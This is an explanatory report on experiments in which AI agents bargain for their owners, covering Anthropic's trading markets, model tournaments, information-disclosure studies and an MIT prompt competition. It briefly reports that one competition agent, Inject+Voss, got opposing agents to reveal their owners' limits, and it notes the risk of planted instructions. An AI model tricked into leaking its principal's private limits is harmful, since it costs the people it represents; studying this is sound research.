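After the trading, participants rated the results of all four runs without knowing which run was real. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic infers that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are losing out.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, Haiku users' losses as sellers and as buyers would have pulled the ratings in opposite directions, and the effects could have cancelled out. Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. With 28 people, a standard test would need a split of at least 20 to 8 to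 distinguish a preference from chance. Owners may therefore have noticed a little, but they clearly didn't notice much, even when they saw the results side by side.

Participants' satisfaction also depended on things other than price. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That purchase would count as a success in a tally of deals, although he presumably got little value from it at any price.

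### Telling the agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked for gentle agents, including one who wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the gap shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was also not significant. The agents did not generally ignore their owners' wishes. One participant asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so from its first listing to its last deal.

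The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ from others in what they own and how they price it. Comparing each person with themselves can't remove that difference, because each person's instructions stayed the same in all four runs. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive instructions changed an item's chance of selling by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither figure was statistically significant.

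Controlling for the asking price also removes one way a hard bargainer might gain, since a high first demand is itself a tough tactic. In *Project Deal*, however, the owner supplied the asking price, so the analysis shows that an instruction to be aggressive had little further effect. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's characteristics and prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

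### Trading books instead of selling goods

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and arranged swaps on a trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how accurately each agent represented its owner's tastes.

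Agents ordered 61% of the possible pairs of the ten books the same way their owners did. That is about 27 of 45 pairs for a typical agent, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic thought this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, and much less because they traded badly. An agent can therefore get a poor result without anyone having exploited it.

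Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This fixes the main weakness of the earlier comparison, because the researchers could change an agent's instructions while keeping its owner and book the same. The model made more difference than the instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, gives figures from Anthropic's report on the 201 employees who took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gained six times as much, or about 0.12.

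The two instructions give agents different goals, which complicates what counts as a "better" deal. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, the cooperative agents sometimes knowingly took less favourable swaps so that everyone would get a book. In doing so, they were following Anthropic's instructions. A ruthless agent that profits from this is facing a generous counterparty, so its 0.02 may be a poor guide to how it would do against an agent that looks after only its own owner.

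*Project Swap* compared switching between two quite different models with making one particular change of wording, so it doesn't show that instructions hardly matter in general. In a negotiation competition at MIT, where entrants competed by writing prompts, the wording did change results.

### Friendly markets and one family of models

Agents in both of Anthropic's markets faced little pressure. The participants were volunteers from a single company, trading with colleagues they would see again. The stakes were small, since the median price in one market was $12 and the stake in the other was a second-hand book. Anthropic says it did not make the first market especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects agents that deal with companies to face attempts to extract private information or plant instructions in messages. Neither experiment tested whether a stronger model's advantage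 would shrink or grow under such pressure.

The agents were also all Claude models. This makes it easier to compare stronger and weaker models, because Opus and Haiku come from the same developer, but the agents may have bargained less hard with each other as a result. When one agent offered $3 for the ping-pong balls and explained that they were a present for itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". This is a single anecdote, and the price may have been reasonable anyway, but the seller's agent might have responded less warmly to a person or another company's agent.

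### A ranking depends on who else is playing

Experiments with several developers' models suggest that stronger models don't always get better deals. In *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, results depended on which role a model played and which model it faced. One model ranked only 11th of 13 in one of the two roles, Alice, so picking a model by its overall score could be a mistake. In the bargaining games, people did significantly better than the language models as Alice but considerably worse in the other role, Bob.

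*GLEE* therefore treats choosing a model as a game itself. Two users each pick a model to represent them, and each user's best pick depends on the other's. Game theorists call this a meta-game because its moves are whole strategies for playing another game.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), built a meta-game from agents that had to divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The entrants were nine versions of language models, players trained by reinforcement learning, and players that followed simple fixed rules. In this method, researchers have the entrants play each other many times and record the average payoff for each pairing. They then look for an equilibrium, a mixture of entrants in which nobody would gain by switching to a different one, and judge each entrant against that mixture. One measure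 is regret, the amount a player could have gained by using the best available alternative.

An invented example shows how the ranking of agents can reverse as the share of tough agents changes. Two agents have $100 to divide. If both are accommodating, they split it evenly. If only one is tough, it gets $70 and the other gets $30. If both are tough, they never agree and get nothing. If a fraction x of the market is tough, an accommodating agent earns 50 − 20x dollars on average and a tough one earns 70(1 − x), so the tough agent earns more only when x is below 0.4.

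| Tough agents in the market | Accommodating agent earns | Tough agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $48 | $63 |
| 40% | $42 | $42 |
| 60% | $38 | $28 |

At equilibrium, 40% of the agents are tough. Tough agents do better than accommodating ones when their share is below that and worse when it is above, so a tough agent would win a tournament that happened to include few of them.

In the meta-game that Smithline and colleagues estimated, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and best balanced the total value of the deals with how fairly the two sides shared it. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. This looks like a general weakness, because Tough doesn't adapt to the model it meets, and it worked on models from two companies. The low exploitability of the OpenAI models is a more limited finding, because a meta-game contains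 only the strategies that researchers put into it. An opponent trained specifically to beat GPT-4o might still have found a weakness. All of these models have since been replaced.

Tough's success seems to conflict with *Project Deal*, where asking agents to bargain hard gained nothing. But a Claude agent told to be aggressive still decides when to concede, while a rigid strategy does not. Xia and colleagues similarly found that a fixed rule chose a buyer's prices better than the language model did. Traders in Anthropic's market could also ignore an unpleasant counterparty and deal with someone else, an option that two agents dividing the same items don't have.

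Smithline and colleagues also found that models made fewer blatant mistakes when their prompts gave more strategic guidance. Advice on how to play may help a model that makes basic errors, even where telling it what attitude to take does little.

### Mistaking a better model for better practice

In *Project Deal*, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same items, without practising beforehand. Suppose a company sells a buying agent that has practised against a popular seller model. In a trial, the agent runs on Opus and pays $3 less per item than an ordinary agent running on Haiku, and the company credits the practice. If the *Project Deal* gap applied here, practice would have contributed only $0.55.

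Written in the earlier notation, with A as the seller model, the trial measured

V(practised Opus, A) − V(ordinary Haiku, A),

which is the sum of two different gains:

[V(practised Opus, A) − V(ordinary Opus, A)] + [V(ordinary Opus, A) − V(ordinary Haiku, A)].

Only the first bracket is the gain from practice. To measure it, the trial needs an ordinary agent built on the same base model as the practised one. Liu, Chen and colleagues made this comparison by testing their trained buyer against the same model before training.

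The mistake can also hide a real gain. If practice improved a Haiku agent enough to match an ordinary Opus agent, a trial comparing the two would make it look as if the Haiku agent had learned nothing.

The same caution applies when the seller's model changes, since every buyer pays more to a tougher seller. Going by Anthropic's estimate, a buyer that practised against a Haiku seller would probably pay an Opus seller about $2.68 more for the same item, even if everything it learned still works.

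In a market with many agents, an agent's results also depend on how the others negotiate. In the invented market above, a tough agent comes out $15 ahead of an accommodating one when 10% of the agents are tough, but $10 behind when 60% are. An agent that had learned to be tough through practice could therefore do well in one trial and badly in another, even with the same base model in both.

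## Does the opening price matter more than knowing what the other side wants?

In Project Deal, an Opus agent sold a ruby for more than a Haiku agent did, partly because its opening price was $20 higher. An agent could also gain from knowing which terms the other side cares about or the most it will pay. A negotiator could use either advantage against a model it has never negotiated with, since neither requires practice against that model.

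### Opening at three times cost

In the 400 listings of Bergemann and colleagues' tournament where a deal could benefit both sides, OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, taking 47.2% of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. It also closed deals more often than any other model, in 98.0% of its negotiations as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller.

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then had the highest concession rate, which is the fraction of its remaining margin that a seller gives up in each round. A seller with a cost of $100 that drops its price from $200 to $150 has a rate of 0.5. The table shows each seller's averages, and its fourth column gives the price those averages would produce after two concessions on an item that cost $100.

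| Seller | Opening price (multiple of cost) | Concession rate | Price after two concessions | Surplus share | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | $141 | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | $134 | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | $125 | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | $124 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1.97 | 0.50 | $124 | 49.6% | 92.1% |

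Gemini-2.5-Pro opened at about twice its cost and still got almost as much as o3, because it conceded slowly. On the $100 item, o3 would drop from $304 to $192, $141 and $119, and Gemini-2.5-Pro from $206 to $160, $134 and $120. The high opening is worth most if the buyer accepts early. (These prices are only a rough guide, since real concessions varied from round to round.)

An opening price of three times cost can be far above any market price. One listing in the simulator is a Dyson hair dryer whose recorded prices ran from $365.49 to $429.99. The simulator set each seller's cost at 60% to 90% of the lowest recorded price, or $219 to $329 for this dryer. A seller with a cost in the middle of that range who opened at o3's average multiple would ask about $830, nearly twice the highest recorded price. Buyers could look up the price history at any time, so they could have seen that such a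 price was far too high.

All five models had the same written advice to open aggressively and then make smaller and smaller concessions, and o3 opened the most aggressively. It may also have bargained better in other ways, so comparing the five models can't show how much of its 77% came from the opening price.

### How concessions find out what a buyer will pay

Suppose a seller has items that cost $30 each and meets three buyers, one after another, who will pay at most $80, $60 and $45. The seller doesn't know these limits. If it has to post one fixed price, the most profitable price is $60, which sells to two buyers for a total profit of $60.

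Now suppose the seller opens at $100 with each buyer and comes down to $75, $57 and then $43. All three refuse $100. The buyer with the $80 limit accepts at $75, the next at $57 and the last at $43. The seller's profits are $45, $27 and $13, or $85 in total, and each buyer has paid nearly as much as it could. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination. The seller needs to open high to collect $75 from the first buyer, and then lower its price to sell to the other two.

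The scheme works only if buyers take the first price they can afford. If the buyer with the $80 limit holds out until the price reaches $43, the seller makes $13 from that buyer too. Zhu and colleagues found that language-model buyers with large budgets often accepted early.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's results this way. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash, 80.4% from GPT-4.1, 77.5% from DeepSeek-V3-0324, 71.2% from Gemini-2.5-Pro and 67.7% from another o3. But all five buyers faced the same listings with the same limits, so these differences reflect how each buyer bargained, not how much it could pay. In this tournament, o3's concessions seem to have sorted buyers by their willingness to hold out, which matters to a seller as much as their limits do.

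The buyers' results also suggest that a good opening is not enough. Buyers' first counteroffers were 34% to 40% below the asking price, depending on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash cut the price by 37%, more than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3-0324 did, yet it ended with the smallest surplus share (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%). Its problem was in later rounds, when it gave up 67% of the remaining gap between its offer and its limit each time, compared with 47% for o3. A buyer that starts $100 below its limit would be $11 below it after two concessions at Flash's rate and $28 below it at o3's.

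Anyone who practiced against Flash would soon learn that waiting gets a better deal, but o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Flash without any practice.

### Selling at a loss to a stubborn buyer

The tournament included 200 listings where no deal could benefit both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 23 of the 200 negotiations (11.5%), Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 3.5%, DeepSeek-V3-0324 in 0.5%, and o3 in none. As the buyer, o3 exceeded its own limit in at most 0.5% of negotiations against any seller.

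GPT-4.1's rate was 11.5% against o3 and averaged 2.3% across all five buyers. Since 2.3% is exactly a fifth of 11.5%, its rate against each of the other four buyers must have been zero, across 800 negotiations. The same calculation gives zero for both Gemini sellers. An owner who tested GPT-4.1 as a seller against only those four buyers would not have found the problem. Its instructions required it to calculate its profit before every decision, but it did not do this reliably against o3.

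Bergemann and colleagues attribute the losses to pressure from o3's aggressive bargaining. Its opening offers are unlikely to fully explain them. Gemini-2.5-Pro made slightly lower first counteroffers than o3 in the ordinary listings, yet no seller took a loss against it in the impossible ones. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, which may have led the weaker sellers to give in. The tournament results don't show which offers or arguments caused the losses.

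### Changing only the opening

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) provides a cleaner test because it changes the opening price and keeps the models the same. It compared ordinary sellers with sellers that used a high opening price as an anchor. When GPT-4o played both sides, the anchoring sellers got higher prices. In negotiations over an apartment, a seller that opened at $2,550 settled at $2,150, and one that opened at $2,850 settled at $2,400, so most of the extra $300 carried over into the final price.

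Buyers appeared more satisfied after facing the anchor in 32 of the 50 pairs of conversations that the experimenters read closely, although they had paid more. A buyer running on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before replying, got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases, so anchoring works much better on some models than on others.

Either side can anchor a negotiation by making the first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, average prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares 1,080 supply-contract negotiations that the buyer opened with 1,080 that the seller opened. The final payment followed a buyer's opening offer closely, but followed a seller's much more loosely.

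A close correlation doesn't prove that the opening caused the result. The buyers had private information about their own circumstances, and their opening terms varied with those circumstances. A buyer who needs the goods badly may open generously and also pay more, even if the opening has no effect on the seller.

### Giving one side the other's preferences

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tested whether knowing what the other side wants helps a negotiator. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, interior and warranty. Randomly drawn weights set how much each term mattered to each agent. The final contract gave each side a score from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract.

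In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The list came with advice on exploiting it, such as using the other side's critical items as leverage and offering just enough for that side to accept. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations for each condition.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
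|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069, more than three times the standard error, so the gain is probably real. The seller lost 0.044, less than twice the standard error, so the loss could be chance. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 gave a nearly identical gain for the buyer (0.070) and a smaller loss for the seller (0.016).

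Even the buyer's gain is doubtful, because more negotiations failed. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If they do, and a failed negotiation counts as zero, the buyer averages about 0.57 when neither side is informed and 0.56 when the seller is, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31. Chance may account for some of the extra failures, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

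This is odd, because the buyer's instructions were the same in both conditions. A seller that ignored the list would have done as well as an uninformed one, so any harm came from how the seller used the information. The general instructions may have contributed. Both agents were told to look for advantageous trades, but also that reaching a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none.

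In 123 completed sales of sedans, the final price depended heavily on the first price named and little on how much either side cared about price. But price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, while the car's model, interior, warranty and service package made up more than half. When the two sides wanted different options on those terms, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got no compensation in price, which differed by less than $1,000 on average from cases where the buyer gave way. A seller could therefore open with a good price and still lose most of the negotiation.

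### Following the concessions turn by turn

To check whether the informed agents had misread the list, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's written reasoning and record what the agent believed about the other side. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the counterparty's five most important terms and the right direction, such as wanting a lower price. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers reached that level more slowly. In one case, the buyer correctly identified the seller's three main priorities before either side had made an offer.

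Much of this accuracy is reading comprehension, because the informed agents had the answers in their instructions. Uninformed agents were less accurate but still did better than chance, so they inferred some information from the conversation.

The next step was to see what agents did with these beliefs. For every revised offer, the researchers calculated how far the agent had moved towards what it thought the other side wanted,

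c = Σ max(0, d × Δ),

where the sum runs over the terms that the agent had mentioned in its reasoning about the other side. Here d is +1 if the agent believed that the counterparty wanted more of the term and −1 if it wanted less, and Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated what the agent had gained on its own K most important terms,

g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ,

where s is +1 if the agent itself wanted more of the term and −1 if it wanted less.

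Suppose a seller's two main priorities are a high price and late delivery, and it believes the buyer wants accessories. If it adds the accessories and raises the price by $3,000, a tenth of its permitted price range, c is 1 and g is (0.1 + 0)/2, or 0.05. If it adds the accessories without raising the price, c is still 1 but g is 0. If it cuts the price by $3,000 and asks for nothing, g is −0.05.

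A good negotiator should have a positive g on the turns when it makes concessions, but in these negotiations g was usually near zero or negative on those turns. Each side's g was lowest when only that side had the list, so the agents with more information got less in return for what they gave away. Sellers generally moved towards what they believed buyers wanted, while buyers held back from what they believed sellers wanted. Sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 behaved the same way, but DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating than Qwen buyers.

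The measure looks at one turn at a time, so it misses the benefit when an agent concedes now and gains from it two turns later. It also penalises some sensible concessions. Buyers always want a lower price and sellers a higher one, so a seller that prioritises price can't lower it without reducing its own g, even when it must do so to close the deal. But neither weakness explains why agents with the list did worse on this measure than agents without it.

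### Making agents state their trades

If the agents knew what to trade but failed to ask for anything in return, a simple remedy would be to make them ask. Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to fill in a short plan before each offer that named a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and the package that combined them.

The plan made no clear difference to the deals. Among informed agents, the buyer's score fell from 0.725 to 0.696 and the seller's rose from 0.440 to 0.463, but given the standard errors, either shift could be chance. A contract is Pareto-efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The distance from each contract to the nearest Pareto-efficient one was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

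The seven-point rise in failures could be chance. In both experiments, the researchers ran a condition in which neither agent had information or a plan, and its failure rate was 13% in one and 5% in the other, a difference of eight points with the same set-up. Either way, the plan brought no visible benefit.

One exchange suggests why. The buyer offered to raise its down payment to 15% in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller, following its own plan, offered to include accessories if the trade-in went back down to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's plan undid the buyer's, and neither agent responded to the other's trade. Both sides also used the same plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent could gain by using it against an opponent that didn't.

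### Revealing the exact limits

An agent can't tell from a ranked list how much the other side would give up for the things it wants. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) went further in *Who Should Know What?* and in some cases gave agents the other side's exact values. They tested ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly by having copies of the same model negotiate with each other.

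In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers on a single item. In the low-information condition, the buyer had only its own value for the item and the seller had only its own cost. In the middle condition, they were also told that some price would benefit both sides. In the full-information condition, both agents had both figures. Talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject.

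The researchers scored each negotiation with the normalised Nash product,

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split 0.75, a 90–10 split 0.36, and no deal 0.

With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement in 21 of 30 negotiations in the middle condition and 28 of 30 with full information. But the agreements were much more lopsided with full information, and their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 agents agreed every time, but their agreements averaged only 0.17.

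The agent that spoke first got most of the surplus. With two messages, the opener makes an offer and the other side can only accept or refuse it. GPT-5.1 sellers that opened got 68.8% of the surplus on average in the middle condition and 97.3% with full information. When the buyer opened, the seller's share was 27.4% in the middle condition and 0.4% with full information. An opener that knows the other side's limit can ask for almost everything, because the other side gains nothing by refusing. With six messages, the GPT-5.1 seller's share was 74.5% when it opened and 32.6% when it didn't. Grok 4.7 kept most of its advantage, getting 98.7% as the opener and 17.4% otherwise.

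These shares come from 15 pairs of values and costs, each tried once with the buyer opening and once with the seller opening. Erdogan and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning setting. Small differences between models might disappear with more pairs or a higher setting, but a rise from 69% to 97% is hard to dismiss.

Full information also prevented Claude Sonnet 5 agents from trying to accept loss-making offers. They did so in 8 of 90 negotiations when they knew only their own figure, in 5 of 90 in the middle condition, and never with full information. Software blocked all 13 deals. In 11 of them, the model recommended rejecting the offer in its written reasoning. Late-2026 models therefore still sometimes try to accept loss-making offers.

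### How knowledge can prevent trade

In a market, buyers and sellers can both use the same knowledge to hold out for a better price, and then nobody trades. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers all named their prices at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next pair, and stopped when a buyer's bid was below the seller's price. Matched pairs traded at the midpoint between their two prices.

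Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $72 and the seller might ask $48, and they trade at $60. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid $50 because that still leaves the seller a profit, and the seller may ask $70 because that still leaves the buyer a gain. They then don't trade, and they lose the $40 surplus.

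Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, compared with telling agents only how the buyers and sellers ranked among themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 markets fell from 94.6% of the possible gains to 64.1%, Grok 4.7 markets from 97.4% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.1 markets from 98.9% to 91.0%. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but some of their prices no longer met. When different models traded with each other, gains fell by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points in all six pairings tested.

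When agents swapped goods instead, the effect of knowing more about the other side's preferences depended on the model and on how complicated the swap was. Each of two agents held more of the item the other preferred, and both were told at the start either how the other ranked the items or exactly how much the other valued them. Exact values lowered the share of possible gains that GPT-6 Sol pairs realised from 97.7% to 90.8%, but raised it from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 pairs. GPT-6 Sol agents used the exact values to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain but shrank the total. In swaps where the second agent had more room to bargain, exact values raised its gain by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total and cut the first agent's by 22.5.

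With ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models and made little difference to GPT-6 Sol. Pairs of GPT-5.1 models achieved 80.4% of the possible gains with exact values, up from 63.8%. Ten goods allow so many possible exchanges that a good one is hard to find, and exact values make it easier.

### Why the same information helps in one case and not another

Informed sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study gained nothing from their information, while GPT-5.1 sellers that knew the buyer's exact value took 97% of the surplus. The agents had different information and different opportunities to use it, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

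A ranked list can help two agents find a contract that suits them both. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, the distance from an efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides had the list. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 likewise came close to the maximum total gain in simple swaps when they had only rankings. But a ranking doesn't include the highest price a buyer would accept. To profit from a ranking, the seller would have to plan a series of trades over many turns, and Cosentino and colleagues' agents were bad at that. An exact limit is much easier to use, since the seller only has to ask for slightly less.

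It also matters who speaks when. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact information to the seller alone in some of their two-message games. When the seller opened, its average gain rose for all ten models compared with the middle condition. When the buyer opened, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. An informed seller that can only accept or reject has nowhere to use what it knows. (The comparison is not perfect, because the buyer also had less information than in the middle condition.)

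For price alone, knowing the other side's limit helps an agent choose its opening, because it can open just inside that limit. Without that information, the agent has to open high and lower its price gradually, as o3 did, and may lose some deals. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it in one experiment. Cosentino and colleagues used older models than Erdogan and colleagues did, and newer models might use a ranked list better.

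How serious a leak is also depends on whether it reveals a preference or a limit. In auctions with four of the models, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they had exact values, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. On this evidence, a buyer's agent that mentions it would like a sedan probably gives away little. An agent that reveals its budget when asked, as Zhu and colleagues' weaker buyers did, gives the seller the figure it needs to set its next price.

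## What won the MIT negotiation competition?

NegoMate, an agent that wrote itself a plan before bargaining, was the overall winner of an online competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Michael Caosun, Harang Ju, Sinan Aral and Jared Curhan, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran in February 2025. Another agent, Inject+Voss, got opposing agents to reveal their side's limit, and it claimed more value than nearly all its rivals. Agents with friendly instructions tended to do better than ruthless ones.

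### One prompt each, on the same model

The organisers recruited entrants through social media, university mailing lists and professional networks. Over two rounds, 278 people took part. They came from more than 40 countries, according to *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the press release on the results from MIT's Sloan business school. Nearly a third described their negotiating experience as considerable or extensive. About a fifth had no background in computer science, which they didn't need because an entry was a written prompt telling an agent how to negotiate. The same prompt had to work for buyers and sellers, and for negotiations the entrant hadn't seen.

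Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The organisers chose it partly because it was cheap. A thousand negotiations over a chair cost about $0.39, compared with $4.89 on the larger GPT-4o. They kept the model's randomness low so that agents would follow their prompts closely and behave similarly each time.

Each agent's instructions began by telling the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiating and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's advice. The agent's role and the facts of the case came next, followed by the entrant's prompt. In pilot tests, agents followed entrants' prompts more faithfully with this opening than without it. This makes the competition a clean comparison of prompts, since nothing else differed between agents. It also makes the agents a little artificial, because few owners would tell an agent to ignore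 what it has learned about bargaining.

### What entrants could practise against

Before each round, entrants could test their prompts in a sandbox. The first sandbox had one scenario, the sale of a used lamp. Entrants could write several prompts, have the resulting agents negotiate with each other, read the conversations and revise. Each entrant then submitted one prompt for a preliminary round with a previously undisclosed scenario, the sale of a used table. The organisers received 254 prompts and had every agent negotiate with every other as both buyer and seller, for a total of 64,262 negotiations.

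After that round, the organisers told entrants how their agents had done and gave them five days to experiment in a second sandbox. It had the lamp scenario and a new one, a rental contract between a landlord and a tenant. The final round had 197 agents and three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent again met every other in both roles, for 38,612 negotiations per scenario. The two rounds together had 180,098 negotiations.

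The organisers picked GPT-4o-mini partly to give entrants quick feedback as they developed their prompts, which implies that the practice agents ran on it too. Entrants could therefore rehearse against the base model they would face, but not against their opponents' instructions. Foster expected experience to carry over only if the instructions were also similar, but some tactics entrants had found in practice still worked.

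The competition results don't show how much an entrant gained from practising, because the organisers compared entrants only with each other, not with an untuned agent facing the same opponents. In a price negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the average score would not have changed even if every entrant had improved at haggling by the same amount. Every opponent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether a prompt developed on one model would work on another.

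### How the organisers scored the agents

The organisers told entrants that they would judge each agent on how much value it claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, the impression it made on its opponents, and how few messages it needed.

The organisers measured the value each side claimed in a price negotiation by comparing the price with what that side could get elsewhere. The seller of the chair could sell it back to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one at a shop for $120. These alternatives serve as reservation prices, so the surplus was $80. If the chair sold for $100, the seller claimed $60 and the buyer $20. If the talks failed, both got zero.

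The contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so the two could trade concessions. Each agent earned up to 3,500 points for the terms it got, or 500 if there was no deal. The value created was the sum of the two sides' points. To measure impressions, the organisers had each agent fill in a questionnaire, designed for human negotiators, about the fairness of the process, the relationship and its satisfaction with the outcome. To check this method, they had a model read 228 earlier negotiations involving people and guess each person's answers. The guesses correlated moderately with the real answers, at 0.58.

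These measures overlap more than they seem to. In the employment scenario, almost every completed contract created 4,290 points in total, give or take 100, while a failed negotiation created 1,000. With a deal rate of 69%, that gives an average of about 3,270, almost exactly what the organisers report. Closing more deals was therefore almost the only way for an agent to raise its score for creating value. Questionnaire scores also depended heavily on whether the agents reached a deal. After a completed chair sale, agents gave their opponents about 5.7 on average, with little variation. The overall average was 4.96, so the average after a failed negotiation must have been around 3.4.

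### Warm agents and dominant agents

The prompts made a large difference. In the chair negotiation, the best agent claimed $49.13 on average, counting failures as zero, and the worst claimed $9.80. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had little effect. But the competition's prompts varied in far more than attitude. Some had many sections of detailed rules, while one, called Loser, was a single line telling the agent to negotiate as badly as possible.

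To find out which styles did well, the organisers had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. A warm prompt tells the agent to be friendly and show that it understands the other side's needs. A dominant prompt tells it to be firm and push for its own interests, for instance by opening with an extreme price. An agent can be both. One of the organisers also scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and agreed with GPT-4.5 fairly well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

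They then estimated the equation

result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + chance variation,

where β₁ is the difference in result that goes with one more point of warmth, for agents with the same dominance. The table turns their estimates into the difference that goes with 50 more points, first over all negotiations and then over completed deals only. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant.

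| Scenario | Average result | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6.00* | −$6.00* | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Chair | $28 | +$3.00* | −$1.00 | +$3.00* | +$4.00* |
| Employment (points) | 1,634 | +112* | −33* | +26 | +28* |
| Rental (points) | 1,900 | +226* | −90* | −17 | +10 |

Warm agents did better in all four scenarios, but the evidence that dominant agents claim more value is clear only for the chair. It is slight for completed employment contracts and absent for the table and the rental contract.

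Warm agents did better because they closed more deals. They did not get better terms, and in three scenarios their terms were worse. According to the summary of the first version of the organisers' paper, warm agents claimed less value in the deals they reached, while dominant ones claimed more. The current summary drops that qualification and associates warmth with better results on all the key measures. The estimates in the current appendix, which supplied the table's figures, still show warm agents claiming less per deal. Both statements are true, and which one matters more may depend on the seller. An owner with only one possible buyer for a chair may care more about closing than an owner with ten.

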